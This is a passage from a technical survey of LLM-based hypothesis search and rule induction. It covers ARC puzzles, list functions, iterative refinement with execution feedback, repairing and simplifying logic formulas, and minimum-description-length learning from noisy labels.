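The accepted hypothesis also wrongly described the shape in all three examples as a 2×2 square with a corner missing. The mistake did no harm because the program didn't use that description.

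GPT-4's summary of the hypotheses was much worse. It described expanding or duplicating the shape "according to the specified pattern" but gave no pattern. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program from it, presumably because the prompt for writing programs also contained the three example pairs. The program passed, but that isn't evidence for the summary, because the summary doesn't determine any output.

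### Where the 2023 system lost the right rules

Wang and colleagues ran several versions of the system on 100 randomly chosen ARC puzzles. In one version, a person picked a correct hypothesis from the 64 that GPT-4 generated, if there was one. In another, GPT-4 received descriptions that people had written for an earlier dataset. The table gives the number of puzzles solved.

| Version | Without repair | With three rounds of repair |
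|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no program | 17 | – |
| 64 programs, no hypotheses | 23 | – |
| Summarized hypotheses | 24 | 30 |
| Human-selected hypotheses | 26 | 33 |
| Human-written hypotheses | 38 | 45 |

These scores are now only of historical interest. Even at the time, a 2020 search program with no language model solved 43 of the same puzzles. But the intermediate figures show where such a system can fail.

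GPT-4 proposed a correct hypothesis for 49 of the 100 puzzles. When a person selected the correct hypothesis, GPT-4 turned it into a correct program for 33 of those 49. When GPT-4 summarized the hypotheses instead, it solved 30 puzzles, 28 of which had a correct hypothesis among the original 64.

Better proposals alone would not have solved all 51 puzzles for which GPT-4 had found no right hypothesis. Even with human-written rules, GPT-4 solved only 45 of the 100. If these included the same 33 puzzles, the human rules helped on just 12 of the 51. Many of the rules that were hard to find were probably also hard to program.

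On these puzzles, most of the difference between 23 and 30 came from repair, although the comparison is often taken to show that writing the rule in English first helps. The version without hypotheses got no repair rounds, and without repair the summarized hypotheses solved 24 puzzles, only one more. Wang and colleagues' results on simpler tasks are better evidence that hypotheses help. Adding them raised accuracy from 61.1% to 73.1% on one-dimensional versions of the puzzles, and from 59% to 69% on list functions. On a set of text-editing tasks, however, GPT-4 scored 94.3% with or without them.

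Running code helped with applying the rules as well as checking them. GPT-4 solved 45 puzzles when it wrote a program to apply a human-written rule to the new grid, but only 19 when it applied the rule without writing one.

### The same search compared with people

Two years later, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, rebuilt the system with GPT-4o and tested it on 100 list functions for which an earlier study had measured human performance. Each function had 11 trials, and the learner had to predict an output on each one, having seen no examples on the first trial and ten by the last.

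People got 52.1% of the predictions right, the search got 48.7%, and GPT-4o writing a program directly got 35.9%. The search solved more functions at least once than people did, but people were more reliable on the functions they had solved.

The 12.8-point gap between the search and direct programming is harder to interpret, because the search could call the model up to 257 times per prediction, while the direct method wrote a single program. Some of the gap must come from having more attempts. In a fair test of the English hypotheses, the direct method would have written a similar number of programs.

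Parab and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the hypotheses with the true rule. A correct hypothesis was among the 64 in 46.4% of trials and among the eight summaries in 34.5%, so summarizing lost about a quarter of the correct hypotheses. The only purpose of summarizing was to save money, and now that models are far cheaper, running all the hypotheses is often simpler.

### How an execution check errs

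A correct rule can be rejected because the program written for it is wrong. This happened on 16 of the 49 ARC puzzles with a correct hypothesis. In one puzzle, the program had to find an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular pattern, which Wang and colleagues say is hard even for human programmers. In another, the human-written rule referred to a "color pattern on the left side", which GPT-4 interpreted as the first three columns. GPT-4's own hypothesis mentioned a 3×3 coloured square and led to a correct program. A description that is clear to a person may therefore be ambiguous to the model that has to program it.

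Translation caused much less trouble on list functions. When a correct hypothesis remained after summarization, Parab and colleagues' search predicted the held-out output correctly 95.9% of the time.

The opposite error occurs when the model writes a correct program from a bad rule, as it did with the summary that specified no pattern. Parab and colleagues measured how often this might happen. When GPT-4o had proposed a correct hypothesis but the summary didn't preserve it, the search still got the held-out output right in 75.3% of trials, compared with 37.0% when GPT-4o had never proposed one. This makes more answers correct, but the check then counts the English rule as good even though the rule didn't determine the program.

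One remedy would be to hide the examples from the model that writes the program. The model would then have only the English hypothesis to work from, so a program that passed would be real evidence for the hypothesis itself. Neither experiment tried this, and it would probably lower the scores, because the model could no longer use the examples to fill in vague hypotheses. Someone who wants only a working rule can more simply treat the program as the rule and the English as a comment.

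Finally, a wrong program can fit the few examples available. Suppose the program for the shape puzzle repeated the shape until the output was six cells wide, instead of placing two copies side by side. All three shapes are three cells wide, so both programs pass. Given a shape two cells wide, however, the program that places two copies would produce a grid of four columns, and the wrong program would produce six.

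Wang and colleagues found this kind of false acceptance on only one ARC puzzle, where a program fitted all the examples but failed on the new input. A later study of ARC with far more samples, described below, found that about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong on the new input. The problem was much worse on list functions. The next table, calculated from Parab and colleagues' counts, shows how reliable a pass was, depending on what GPT-4o had proposed.

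| Right hypothesis | Share of trials | Some program fitted every example | Share of those that failed the held-out output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the eight summaries | 34% | 97% | 2% |
| Proposed, but lost in the summary | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Never proposed | 54% | 35% | 71% |

Passing the examples was strong evidence for a rule only when the right rule was among the candidates. However, the 71% figure probably exaggerates the danger, because a right hypothesis is least likely in the trials with the fewest examples. Of the roughly 5,500 trials, 500 had no examples, so any program would pass. A breakdown by number of examples would show how quickly the false acceptances disappear.

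When no program fitted every example, at least one of the closest programs still got the held-out output right in about 40% of trials. A wrong rule often gives the right answer for a particular list, so a single held-out example is weak evidence that a rule is correct. GPT-4o compared meanings and judged that 45.4% of the programs that passed the held-out example did not match the true rule. Some of these judgements may be mistaken, but the share is too large to treat the accuracy figures as rates of finding the rule.

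### Writing a program or predicting the output

A system can also predict the new output directly from the examples, without constructing a rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, call this "transduction" and call writing a program "induction". Induction looks for a function f with f(x) = y for every example pair (x, y), then applies f to the new input.

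Program writing and direct prediction used separately trained copies of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. People wrote 160 programs by hand, and other models varied and recombined them to produce the training puzzles. With the same 200,000 training puzzles and two attempts at each test puzzle, program writing solved 30.5% of ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles and direct prediction solved 29.75%. The direct model also used *test-time training*, further training on each puzzle's own examples before answering.

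The two methods solved largely different puzzles. When Li and colleagues retrained both with different random starting points, each method solved much the same puzzles as before, so the difference wasn't just luck. Programs worked better for counting and for combining several operations, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

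Exactness explains much of the programs' advantage. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that rules combine well only if each one computes exactly what it states, because errors accumulate when one approximation feeds into another. If a network performs each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time, while a correct program always does. But exactness doesn't help when nobody can write down the condition, as with many judgements about shape.

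The execution check also provides a simple way to combine the methods. Li and colleagues' system samples programs first, and if any of them fits all the examples, it uses one of those. Otherwise it falls back on direct prediction, which always gives an answer but has no comparable test. The combination solved 43.25% of the puzzles. With a larger training set and up to 20,000 programs per puzzle, program writing reached 38%, direct prediction 43% and the combination 56.75%, close to the average human score of 60.2%. (The direct model had 100,000 additional training examples in this comparison, so its lead is not a clean result.)

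Program writing needs many samples. A version that used less compute, sampling only a few hundred programs per puzzle, solved 4% of a private set of puzzles, while direct prediction solved 18%. Even so, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), all the top scores at the time came from systems that combined the two methods, and the best systems using only one scored around 40%.

A recent experiment with a much simpler program search supports the same conclusion. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a search that uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set, for $0.000035 each. The neural system that won the 2025 competition scored 24%, and combining it with the search gave 31.53%, although these last two scores may come from different puzzles.

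### Program-writing systems from 2024 to 2026

Since 2023, systems that propose and test rules have become much better at solving the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The table shows five of these systems. Moghe and Chin (2026) built the last one listed, and their paper, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, is the source of the scores and costs for Jeremy Berman's two systems and Eric Pang's.

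| System | What it proposes | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Many Python programs | 42% | about $400 |
| Berman, 2024 | Python programs, improved over generations | 53.6% | $29 |
| Pang, 2025 | Python programs that share a growing library | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Berman, 2025 | Instructions in English, improved over generations | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Moghe and Chin, 2026 | Patterns in English, then a Python program | 67.25% | $0.62 |

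The scores are not strictly comparable, because the systems used different models and sometimes different puzzles. All five compare a candidate's outputs with the recorded ones, but Berman's 2025 system writes its candidates in English instead of code, so a language model has to carry them out. Its check can therefore reject a good rule because the model made a mistake, but the system can use rules that are easy to state in English and awkward to program. Berman also switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the stronger Grok-4, so the 26-point gain doesn't show that English works better than code.

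Moghe and Chin provide the clearest evidence of what limits such systems now. They used one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its long reasoning switched off. When asked to answer in one step, the model solved 15.5% of the 400 public puzzles. In their first system, five copies of the model independently looked for patterns and described them in English. Another copy read all five descriptions, wrote a program and tested it on the examples. This system solved 57.5% of the puzzles.

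Unlike the 2023 system, this one doesn't condense the descriptions before writing code. It chose programs by their accuracy on the examples, which scored about 95% as high as a perfect choice among the same programs would have. Most of the remaining failures were therefore puzzles for which no candidate program was right. Letting the system look for new patterns when its programs failed raised the score to 67.25%.

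The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top three entries relied on test-time training and combinations of methods. The company Poetiq built a system in which a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, repeatedly revised its solutions using feedback. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

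A year later, the puzzles were nearly solved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen's system ran offline, so it could not call a larger model over the internet.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry, which reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several agents based on an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, write and test programs in separate workspaces. A further step then inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids, so the final answer may differ from the output of any program that passed the examples. This step can correct an error that the examples didn't reveal, but it removes the guarantee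 that the answer follows from a tested rule. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, so it can't be credited to program writing alone.

High scores also don't show that these systems can find unfamiliar rules of every kind. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This strongly suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles. The private puzzles are new, but they resemble the public ones, and Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this helps.

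ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games without instructions. The system has to produce its own examples by making moves and seeing what happens. Frieder's agents test hypotheses about a game with short series of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

What a system remembers between moves greatly affects its score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led in that set-up with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a "provider adapter", which, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.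 The winning paper in the 2026 competition goes further by giving the model a complete record of its observations and moves. The model can search this record with code, so it can test a new rule against everything that has already happened in the game.

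## Using a rule's errors to propose a better one

Running a rule on every example shows where it fails and what it gets wrong. For the three lists of numbers, the smallest-item rule fails only on [6,1,7]. The proposer has to start again if the verifier only rejects the rule. But if the verifier also reports the failed list, the expected output (6) and the actual output (1), the proposer may find that 6, like the other expected outputs, 3 and 2, comes first in its list.

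Such a report contains no new facts, since the proposer already had all three lists and could have found the error by applying its rule to each of them. The report is useful because language models often skip that check or get it wrong.

Popper, the logic system that learns from failures, never tries a candidate that an earlier failure has ruled out. A language model receives the failure only as text, so it can propose the same rule again.

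### Iterative hypothesis refinement

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested a loop they call iterative hypothesis refinement. The proposer writes N candidate rules from the seen examples. An interpreter, an ordinary program, applies each rule to those examples, and the rule's score is the share of outputs it gets right. The system selects the highest-scoring rule and stops if that rule gets every seen example right. Otherwise the proposer receives the rule and the examples it got wrong, and writes N new candidates. After at most T rounds, the researchers test the selected rule on held-out examples.

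They ran the loop with GPT-4 on four datasets. In ACRE, the rule states which objects switch on a light. In MiniSCAN, the rule is a small grammar that translates made-up words into sequences of colours. The third dataset consists of list functions, and the fourth, MiniARC, contains ARC-style puzzles on five-by-five grids. For the last two, GPT-4 wrote its rules in English, then translated them into Python for the interpreter to run.

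The table shows the share of tasks on which every held-out example was solved correctly. The last row is self-refine, a variant in which GPT-4 applied its own rules and wrote its own feedback, without an interpreter.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rule | 28% | 0% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 1 candidate, 1 round | 45% | 46% | 42.4% | 3.8% |
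| 5 candidates, 1 round | 48% | 70% | 52.4% | 9.2% |
| 1 candidate, up to 3 rounds | 47% | 95% | 52.8% | 6.9% |
| 5 candidates, up to 3 rounds | 59% | 85% | 61.2% | 14.6% |
| Self-refine | 32% | 0% | 52.0% | 9.2% |

These results are dated, but the differences between the rows are still informative. The full loop beat direct answering by a wide margin on the first three datasets, but on MiniARC it solved only one more task out of 130. Direct answering got 33.1% of MiniARC's individual grids right, compared with 18.7% for the full loop. A wrong rule tends to fail on every grid in a task, while direct answering can still get some of them right. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend on matching visual patterns. Direct prediction also did well on full-sized puzzles of that kind.

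On MiniSCAN, proposing one candidate grammar per round worked better than proposing five. Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because choosing the best of five on the seen examples can favour a grammar that fits those examples but generalizes badly.

### Stating a rule and applying it

GPT-4 was much better at writing rules than at following them. Qiu and colleagues took the rules from the full loop and had GPT-4, instead of the interpreter, apply them to the held-out examples. On MiniSCAN, the share of tasks solved fell from 85% to zero. It also fell on list functions (from 61.2% to 50%), ACRE (from 59% to 47%) and MiniARC (from 14.6% to 5.4%). Neither telling GPT-4 to think step by step nor taking a majority vote over five attempts closed the gap.

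The fall to zero makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because a task counted as solved only if all ten held-out phrases were correct. GPT-4 translated 67.6% of the individual MiniSCAN phrases correctly, compared with 93.3% for the interpreter. At 67.6% per phrase, it would get all ten right only about 2% of the time if its errors were independent.

By the same arithmetic, a model that applies rules this unreliably shouldn't check its own. A MiniSCAN task has 14 seen examples. If GPT-4 applied a perfect grammar to them with the same accuracy, it would report four or five errors on average, and the grammar would pass all 14 only about 0.4% of the time. The proposer would then try to repair a correct grammar. Self-refine, in which the model checks its own rules, scored 46.3% on single MiniSCAN phrases, below the 61.7% for direct answers. It did help on list functions, which are easier to apply,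 but less than the interpreter did.

Later models seem to have more trouble finding a rule than following one. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules. Most did better when given only the rule than when given 512 examples without it. When models had to find the rule themselves, the rule they stated usually reproduced the examples but seldom matched the hidden rule. *MatheMagic* interprets this as evidence that models apply rules well but induce them poorly, although reproducing the examples only tests whether the stated rule is consistent with them.

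A language model can still misapply a rule when the input is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, could tell if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told the model to assume that they were, scan from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as they got longer. A one-line program does this without error, so a system should run its rules as code wherever it can.

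### Whether the errors help or only the extra attempts

A system that revises its rules also gets more attempts, and more attempts help even without feedback. Qiu and colleagues' full loop could test 15 candidates, compared with five for their best single-round version. They didn't test 15 candidates in a single round, a comparison that would have shown how much the feedback added.

Their table allows a rougher comparison between three rounds of one candidate, which produce at most three rules (two of them written after feedback), and five rules written without feedback. The three-round version did about as well on ACRE and list functions, slightly worse on MiniARC, and far better on MiniSCAN (95% compared with 70%). Feedback therefore seems to have helped at least as much as two extra attempts on three of the datasets. It may have helped most on MiniSCAN because a grammar has separate parts,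 and a wrong translation often shows which part is wrong.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the missing control on a related task, repairing short Python programs. Three small models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, had up to eight retries after a failed program. In the first condition, they received only the original prompt again. The second condition added their failed program and a notice that it was wrong, the third also added the failed test, and the fourth also added an instruction to diagnose the mistake first.

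The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try. Showing it the failed test raised this to 68.8%, but repeating the original prompt raised it to 74.9%. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically tied. At every size, giving the details of the failed test made no measurable difference compared with only reporting the failure.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When a model received its own failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were near-copies, compared with 2% to 14% when it started from scratch. The loss was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, so it may be negligible for the strongest current models, which Verma did not test.

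On at least some tasks, stronger models have also gained less from feedback than from fresh attempts. *InteractBench* (2026) uses programming problems in which part of the input is hidden and the program has to query for it. With five rounds of revision, the stronger models solved more problems than with a single attempt, but fewer than with five independent attempts. The feedback helped fix some execution errors but couldn't supply an idea the models had missed.

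Anchoring also occurs when models revise rules. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to add exceptions instead of looking for a new rule. In one case, it first proposed removing the number 2 from the list. When that rule failed, it proposed removing 6 if the list contained one, and otherwise removing 2. Each exception fixes a known error, but if the original idea was wrong, the rule gradually becomes a lookup table for the known cases.

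Revision can also make a rule written in words worse. In a test from *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), models had to infer from a few pairs of phrases how to translate one language into another. Self-refine often did worse than a plain prompt, even though a program compared the outputs with the correct answers. *Think Through a Bottleneck* attributes this to models losing detail each time they restate a rule in English and applying their rules inconsistently.

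Feedback can be much more valuable when it contains new cases. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of text strings. A program called the teacher compares each candidate with the target pattern and returns strings on which the two disagree. If the target were "exactly four digits" and the model proposed "one or more digits", the teacher might return 12345. On the hardest groups of tasks in two datasets, models succeeded 38.1% and 74.1% of the time with counterexamples, compared with 3.2% and 38.9% with ordinary prompting.

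Not all of this gain came from the counterexamples. The system also prompted the model to prefer simple patterns and reflect on its last attempt, and it sent back any pattern that failed an example already in the prompt. This check was needed because models often proposed patterns that contradicted those examples.

The main limitation is that someone trying to discover a rule has no teacher who knows it. Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher could instead use tests or constraints that the rule must satisfy. In the three-list example, feedback about the original lists could not test the rival rule about three-item lists, but a user could test it by supplying a four-item list and its output.

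### One formula for several small worlds

Logical formulas are a good test of refinement because a program can check them exactly, object by object. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. Each problem describes several small worlds, most with 5 to 12 objects. Objects may have the properties P and Q, and the relations R and S link pairs of objects. Labels show which objects belong to a hidden concept, and the solver has to write one formula φ(x) that is true of exactly those objects in every world. For example, ∃y(R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) means that x has an R-link to some object with property P.

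The main version has 375 problems, with 4 to 10 worlds each. A second version adds worlds in which the formula must get at least one label wrong. A third hides some of the facts, and a formula passes if at least one way of filling them in makes it fit.

Random worlds would fail to rule out many wrong formulas. The problem generator therefore keeps a pool of about 1,500 wrong formulas and accepts a new world only if that world refutes at least one formula that earlier worlds did not. It also discards any problem that a formula without quantifiers ("some" or "every") can solve.

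Grok 4 solved 50.7% of the problems in the main version with one attempt at each, GPT-5.4 solved 43.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 23.7%, and GPT-4o solved none. One recurring mistake was to replace a condition on every linked object with a condition on just one of them. A symbolic program built on the logic solver Z3 and tailored to this version solved 65.9% without a language model.

Many of the models' correct formulas were long lists of special cases. Batzoglou tested the correct formulas on new worlds and compared their length with that of the reference formula, which was used to generate the labels. GPT-5.4's formulas matched 92.6% of the new worlds when they were at most one symbol longer than the reference, and 24.8% when they were longer than that.

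### Repairing and simplifying a formula

*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) combines this exact checking with repeated proposals. A language model writes one formula, and a program evaluates it on every object. A *false positive* is an object outside the concept that the formula accepts. A *false negative* is an object in the concept that the formula rejects.

The program then tries to repair the formula before calling the model again. It can delete or loosen parts of the formula, or add short conditions. It can add a restriction r to remove false positives, giving φ ∧ r ("φ and r"), or an exception e to include objects the formula wrongly rejects, giving φ ∨ e ("φ or e"). It can also combine the two. The program chooses r and e by testing a library of conditions on the labelled objects.

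In a world of five objects, the model might propose that an object belongs to the concept if it points to a red object. Bold entries are errors.

| Object | Points to | Red | Striped | In the concept | Points to a red object | ...and is not red | ...or is striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b | c | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| c | e | yes | no | no | **yes** | no | no |
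| d | a | no | yes | yes | **no** | **no** | yes |
| e | a | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The first formula wrongly includes c and excludes d. The restriction "is not red" excludes c but keeps a and b. The exception "is striped" then includes d and still excludes c. The repaired formula, "points to a red object and is not red, or is striped", gets all five labels right.

Once a formula fits every label, the program simplifies it. It accepts a change only if the result is simpler and makes the same prediction for every labelled object. Here it can delete "points to a red object", which leaves "is not red or is striped". It can then delete "is striped", which leaves "is not red". All three formulas fit, and the repair had hidden a much simpler rule. (The benchmark itself excludes problems this easy.)

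The long and short formulas aren't logically equivalent, though. If a new object is neither red nor striped and points to nothing red, the repaired formula excludes it, while "is not red" accepts it. Simplification can therefore change what a rule predicts for new cases, and the labelled objects don't show whether the change is an improvement.

After each round, the program ranks every formula found so far, putting those that fit all the labels first, then those with fewer errors, then shorter ones. The top formula, called the frontier, goes into the next prompt with its errors and the model's first formula. It stays the frontier until a better one appears. In Qiu and colleagues' loop, each round chose only among its own candidates, so a bad round could replace a good rule with a worse one. The program calls the model at most six times per problem.

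In one run, Grok 4.3 first proposed that x has an S-link to an object with property P. This produced 7 false positives and 10 false negatives. The repair program changed the rule to require two S-links in a row ending at an object with property P, which left only 3 false negatives. In the next call, Grok proposed that the final object could have property P or Q, which fitted every label.

Batzoglou chose this run as an illustration, and its neat sequence is not typical. In the runs where every repair could be traced, repair reduced the errors in 83% to 98% of the wrong formulas, depending on the model, but made only 1% to 8% of them fit immediately. After statistical adjustment, the model's next formula was not reliably more likely to be right when it followed a partial repair.

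### What the repeated checks achieved

The comparison method repeats the original prompt each round, up to the same limit of six rounds, and keeps the best formula. This controls for extra attempts, unlike Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Hypothesis Frontier solved more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points, and seven of the nine 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

Three comparisons used a set of 300 problems, where the gains were 16 to 19 points. The other six used 64 of the harder problems from that set, and the next table gives their results. "Fits" means the final formula matches every label in the given worlds. "Holds" means the formula also matches every label in all the new worlds generated for that problem.

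| Model | First formula fits | Hypothesis Frontier fits | Repeated prompt fits | Hypothesis Frontier holds | Repeated prompt holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 32.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 32.8% | 28.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 51.6% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4% | 34.4% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 7.8% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
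| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9% | 28.1% | 21.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The nine comparisons are not fully independent, because the figures for the last three models in the table come from the same runs as the results on the 300 problems. There was also only one run for each model, method and problem.

Of the two methods, only Hypothesis Frontier reports errors to the model, repairs formulas and simplifies them. The round-by-round figures separate the effects of these steps a little. On the 300 problems, repair and simplification raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 17.3% to 28.7% before the model had received any feedback. A second call, with the best formula and its errors in the prompt, raised the rate to 55.0%, a gain of 26 points, compared with 14 points for a second call with the original prompt.

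Gemini 3.5 Flash also gained more from its second call with feedback than without (23 points compared with 9), and so did both GPT-5.6 models on the 64 harder problems. Kimi K2.7 Code and Grok 4.5 gained slightly less with feedback. So seeing errors seems to help some strong models, though not Verma's small ones. The comparison is rough, because repair had already solved some of the problems before the second call. Testing feedback and repair separately would give a clearer answer.

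The last two columns of the table are less encouraging, because Hypothesis Frontier's advantage shrank on the new worlds. Across the six models, it found formulas that fitted in 204 cases, compared with 152 for the repeated prompt. Only 91 of its formulas held on the new worlds, compared with 85 for the repeated prompt.

Even those six came mostly from a final round of simplification after the search ended. Before that round, 86 of Hypothesis Frontier's formulas held. The formulas from the repeated prompt were not simplified, although the same program could have shortened them too. So on these hard problems, the loop of feedback and repair mainly produced rules that fitted the given worlds but failed elsewhere. This is partly because the additional problems it solved were harder. The model's first formula had typically mislabelled about a third of the objects in them.

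Length almost perfectly separated the formulas that held on new worlds from those that didn't. In an analysis of the runs on the 64 problems, all 85 fitting formulas that were no longer than the reference held on the new worlds, but only two of the 115 that were more than 25 symbols longer did. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitting formulas averaged 256 symbols before the final simplification and 197 after it, so most of them probably described only the particular worlds they were fitted to.

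But when two formulas for the same problem were both longer than the reference, the shorter one did no better on new worlds. This fits the counting argument for short rules, in which short formulas do well only because there are few of them. Nobody knows the length of the reference formula in practice, but a formula with hundreds of symbols is suspect.

Simplification usually had little effect. On the 64 problems, it shortened 46% of the fitting formulas, but the share of cases with a formula that held rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%. Occasionally the effect was large. One formula went from 762 symbols to 16 and then matched all five new worlds, where the longer version had matched none.

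A symbolic search that starts with short formulas avoids much of this trouble. The tailored Z3 program fitted 59.7% of the 300 problems, and its formulas held on 54.3%, more than Hypothesis Frontier achieved with any model on that set (at most 45.3%). The program had an advantage because its templates suited the benchmark's kinds of formula. On the 64 harder problems, its formulas held on only 25%, a smaller share than with either GPT-5.6 model. The two approaches solved partly different problems, so running Hypothesis Frontier only on those the Z3 program had failed to solve raised the share of the 300 with a formula that held to 61.8%, averaged over two models.

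### Revising one rule or several

Both refinement loops build on only the highest-ranked rule, which isn't always the best one to revise. Grok's first formula made 17 errors but was only two changes away from a formula that fitted. If the pool had also contained a patchwork of exceptions with five errors, it would have ranked above the formula, and later rounds would have patched it further.

Tree search can avoid this by writing several revisions of each rule as separate branches and returning to an earlier rule when a branch stops improving. A rule with many errors can then stay in the search if it represents a different idea. However, exploring more rules leaves fewer calls for revising each one. For example, six calls are enough to write one rule and revise it five times, or to write three rules and revise each once.

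Results in Hypothesis Frontier hint that asking for more candidates doesn't automatically help. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a variant that asked for three formulas in each later round solved 56.3% of the 300 problems, while the version that asked for one solved 67.3%. The variant also used a different repair procedure, so the number of formulas may not be the reason it solved fewer.

A wider search is also more likely to find a rule that fits by chance if it scores every branch on the same labelled objects. Holding back one or two worlds to check candidate rules could guard against this, but Hypothesis Frontier used its new worlds only to measure the final result.

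## Noisy facts and sets of rules: when one counterexample should not reject a rule

A strict consistency test is reliable only if every fact is labeled correctly. If each of 20 facts independently has a 10% chance of being mislabeled, the right rule agrees with all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). In the other 88% of cases, any rule that passes must reproduce at least one wrong label.

*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes how a logic program overfits noisy facts. If the main rule doesn't cover a mislabelled fact, the system has to add another rule just for that fact, so programs that overfit are often too long.

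A more tolerant test needs a criterion for which errors to allow. It can penalize a rule's length as well as its errors, assign each rule a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it, or allow only false positives or only false negatives.

### Charging for length as well as errors

Suppose someone labels 20 shoes as suitable or unsuitable for business. The right rule is that a shoe is suitable if it is formal and leather, which is true of ten of the shoes. But two labels are wrong: a grey formal leather shoe is labeled "unsuitable", and a red sneaker is labeled "suitable".

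Under the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), the best rule is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, turn this into a simple cost:

cost = literals + false positives + false negatives.

A literal is a single condition or conclusion. The right rule, suitable(A) :- formal(A), leather(A), has three. The table compares it with some alternatives.

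| Candidate | Literals | False positives | False negatives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (no shoe is suitable) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Every shoe is suitable | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Formal and leather | 3 | 1 | 1 | **5** |
| Formal and leather, or a red sneaker | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Formal and leather and black, blue or white, or a red sneaker | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The last program is long because rules of this kind can't express "not grey". It needs a separate four-literal rule for each of the other three colours, plus three literals for the red sneaker. Even if no shorter program fits every label, the short rule is only a third as long, counting its two exceptions. It is also better on new shoes, since the long program would reject every grey formal leather shoe and accept every red sneaker.

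An extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more labels than it has literals. The red-sneaker rule has three literals and corrects one label. If four red sneakers had the label "suitable", the rule would shorten the total description, and the system would add it. A system that uses MDL therefore ignores scattered labelling mistakes but learns systematic ones, such as those of a person who always misjudges red sneakers.

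Hocquette and colleagues' system, MaxSynth, finds the program with the lowest cost. It builds on Popper but keeps any small rule that covers at least one positive example, even if the rule also covers negative ones. A solver then chooses the combination of rules with the lowest total cost. When a rule entails a negative example, Popper can skip all of the rule's generalizations, but with noisy data one of them might be the best rule. MaxSynth skips a more specific version of a rule only if that version has more literals than the original rule has true positives, because its length would then add more to the cost than its correct predictions could remove. It has similar limits for more general rules. In Hocquette and colleagues' experiments, these limits cut learning times by up to 99%, and the system handled up to 30% noise.

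MaxSynth provably finds the program with the lowest cost, but that program may not be the right one. With few positive examples, the lowest-cost program may contain no rules. The first-item rule for the three lists of numbers has two literals, so its cost is 2, compared with 3 for no rule. With two lists, the costs would be equal. The shoe rule needs at least four positive examples to have a lower cost than no rule.

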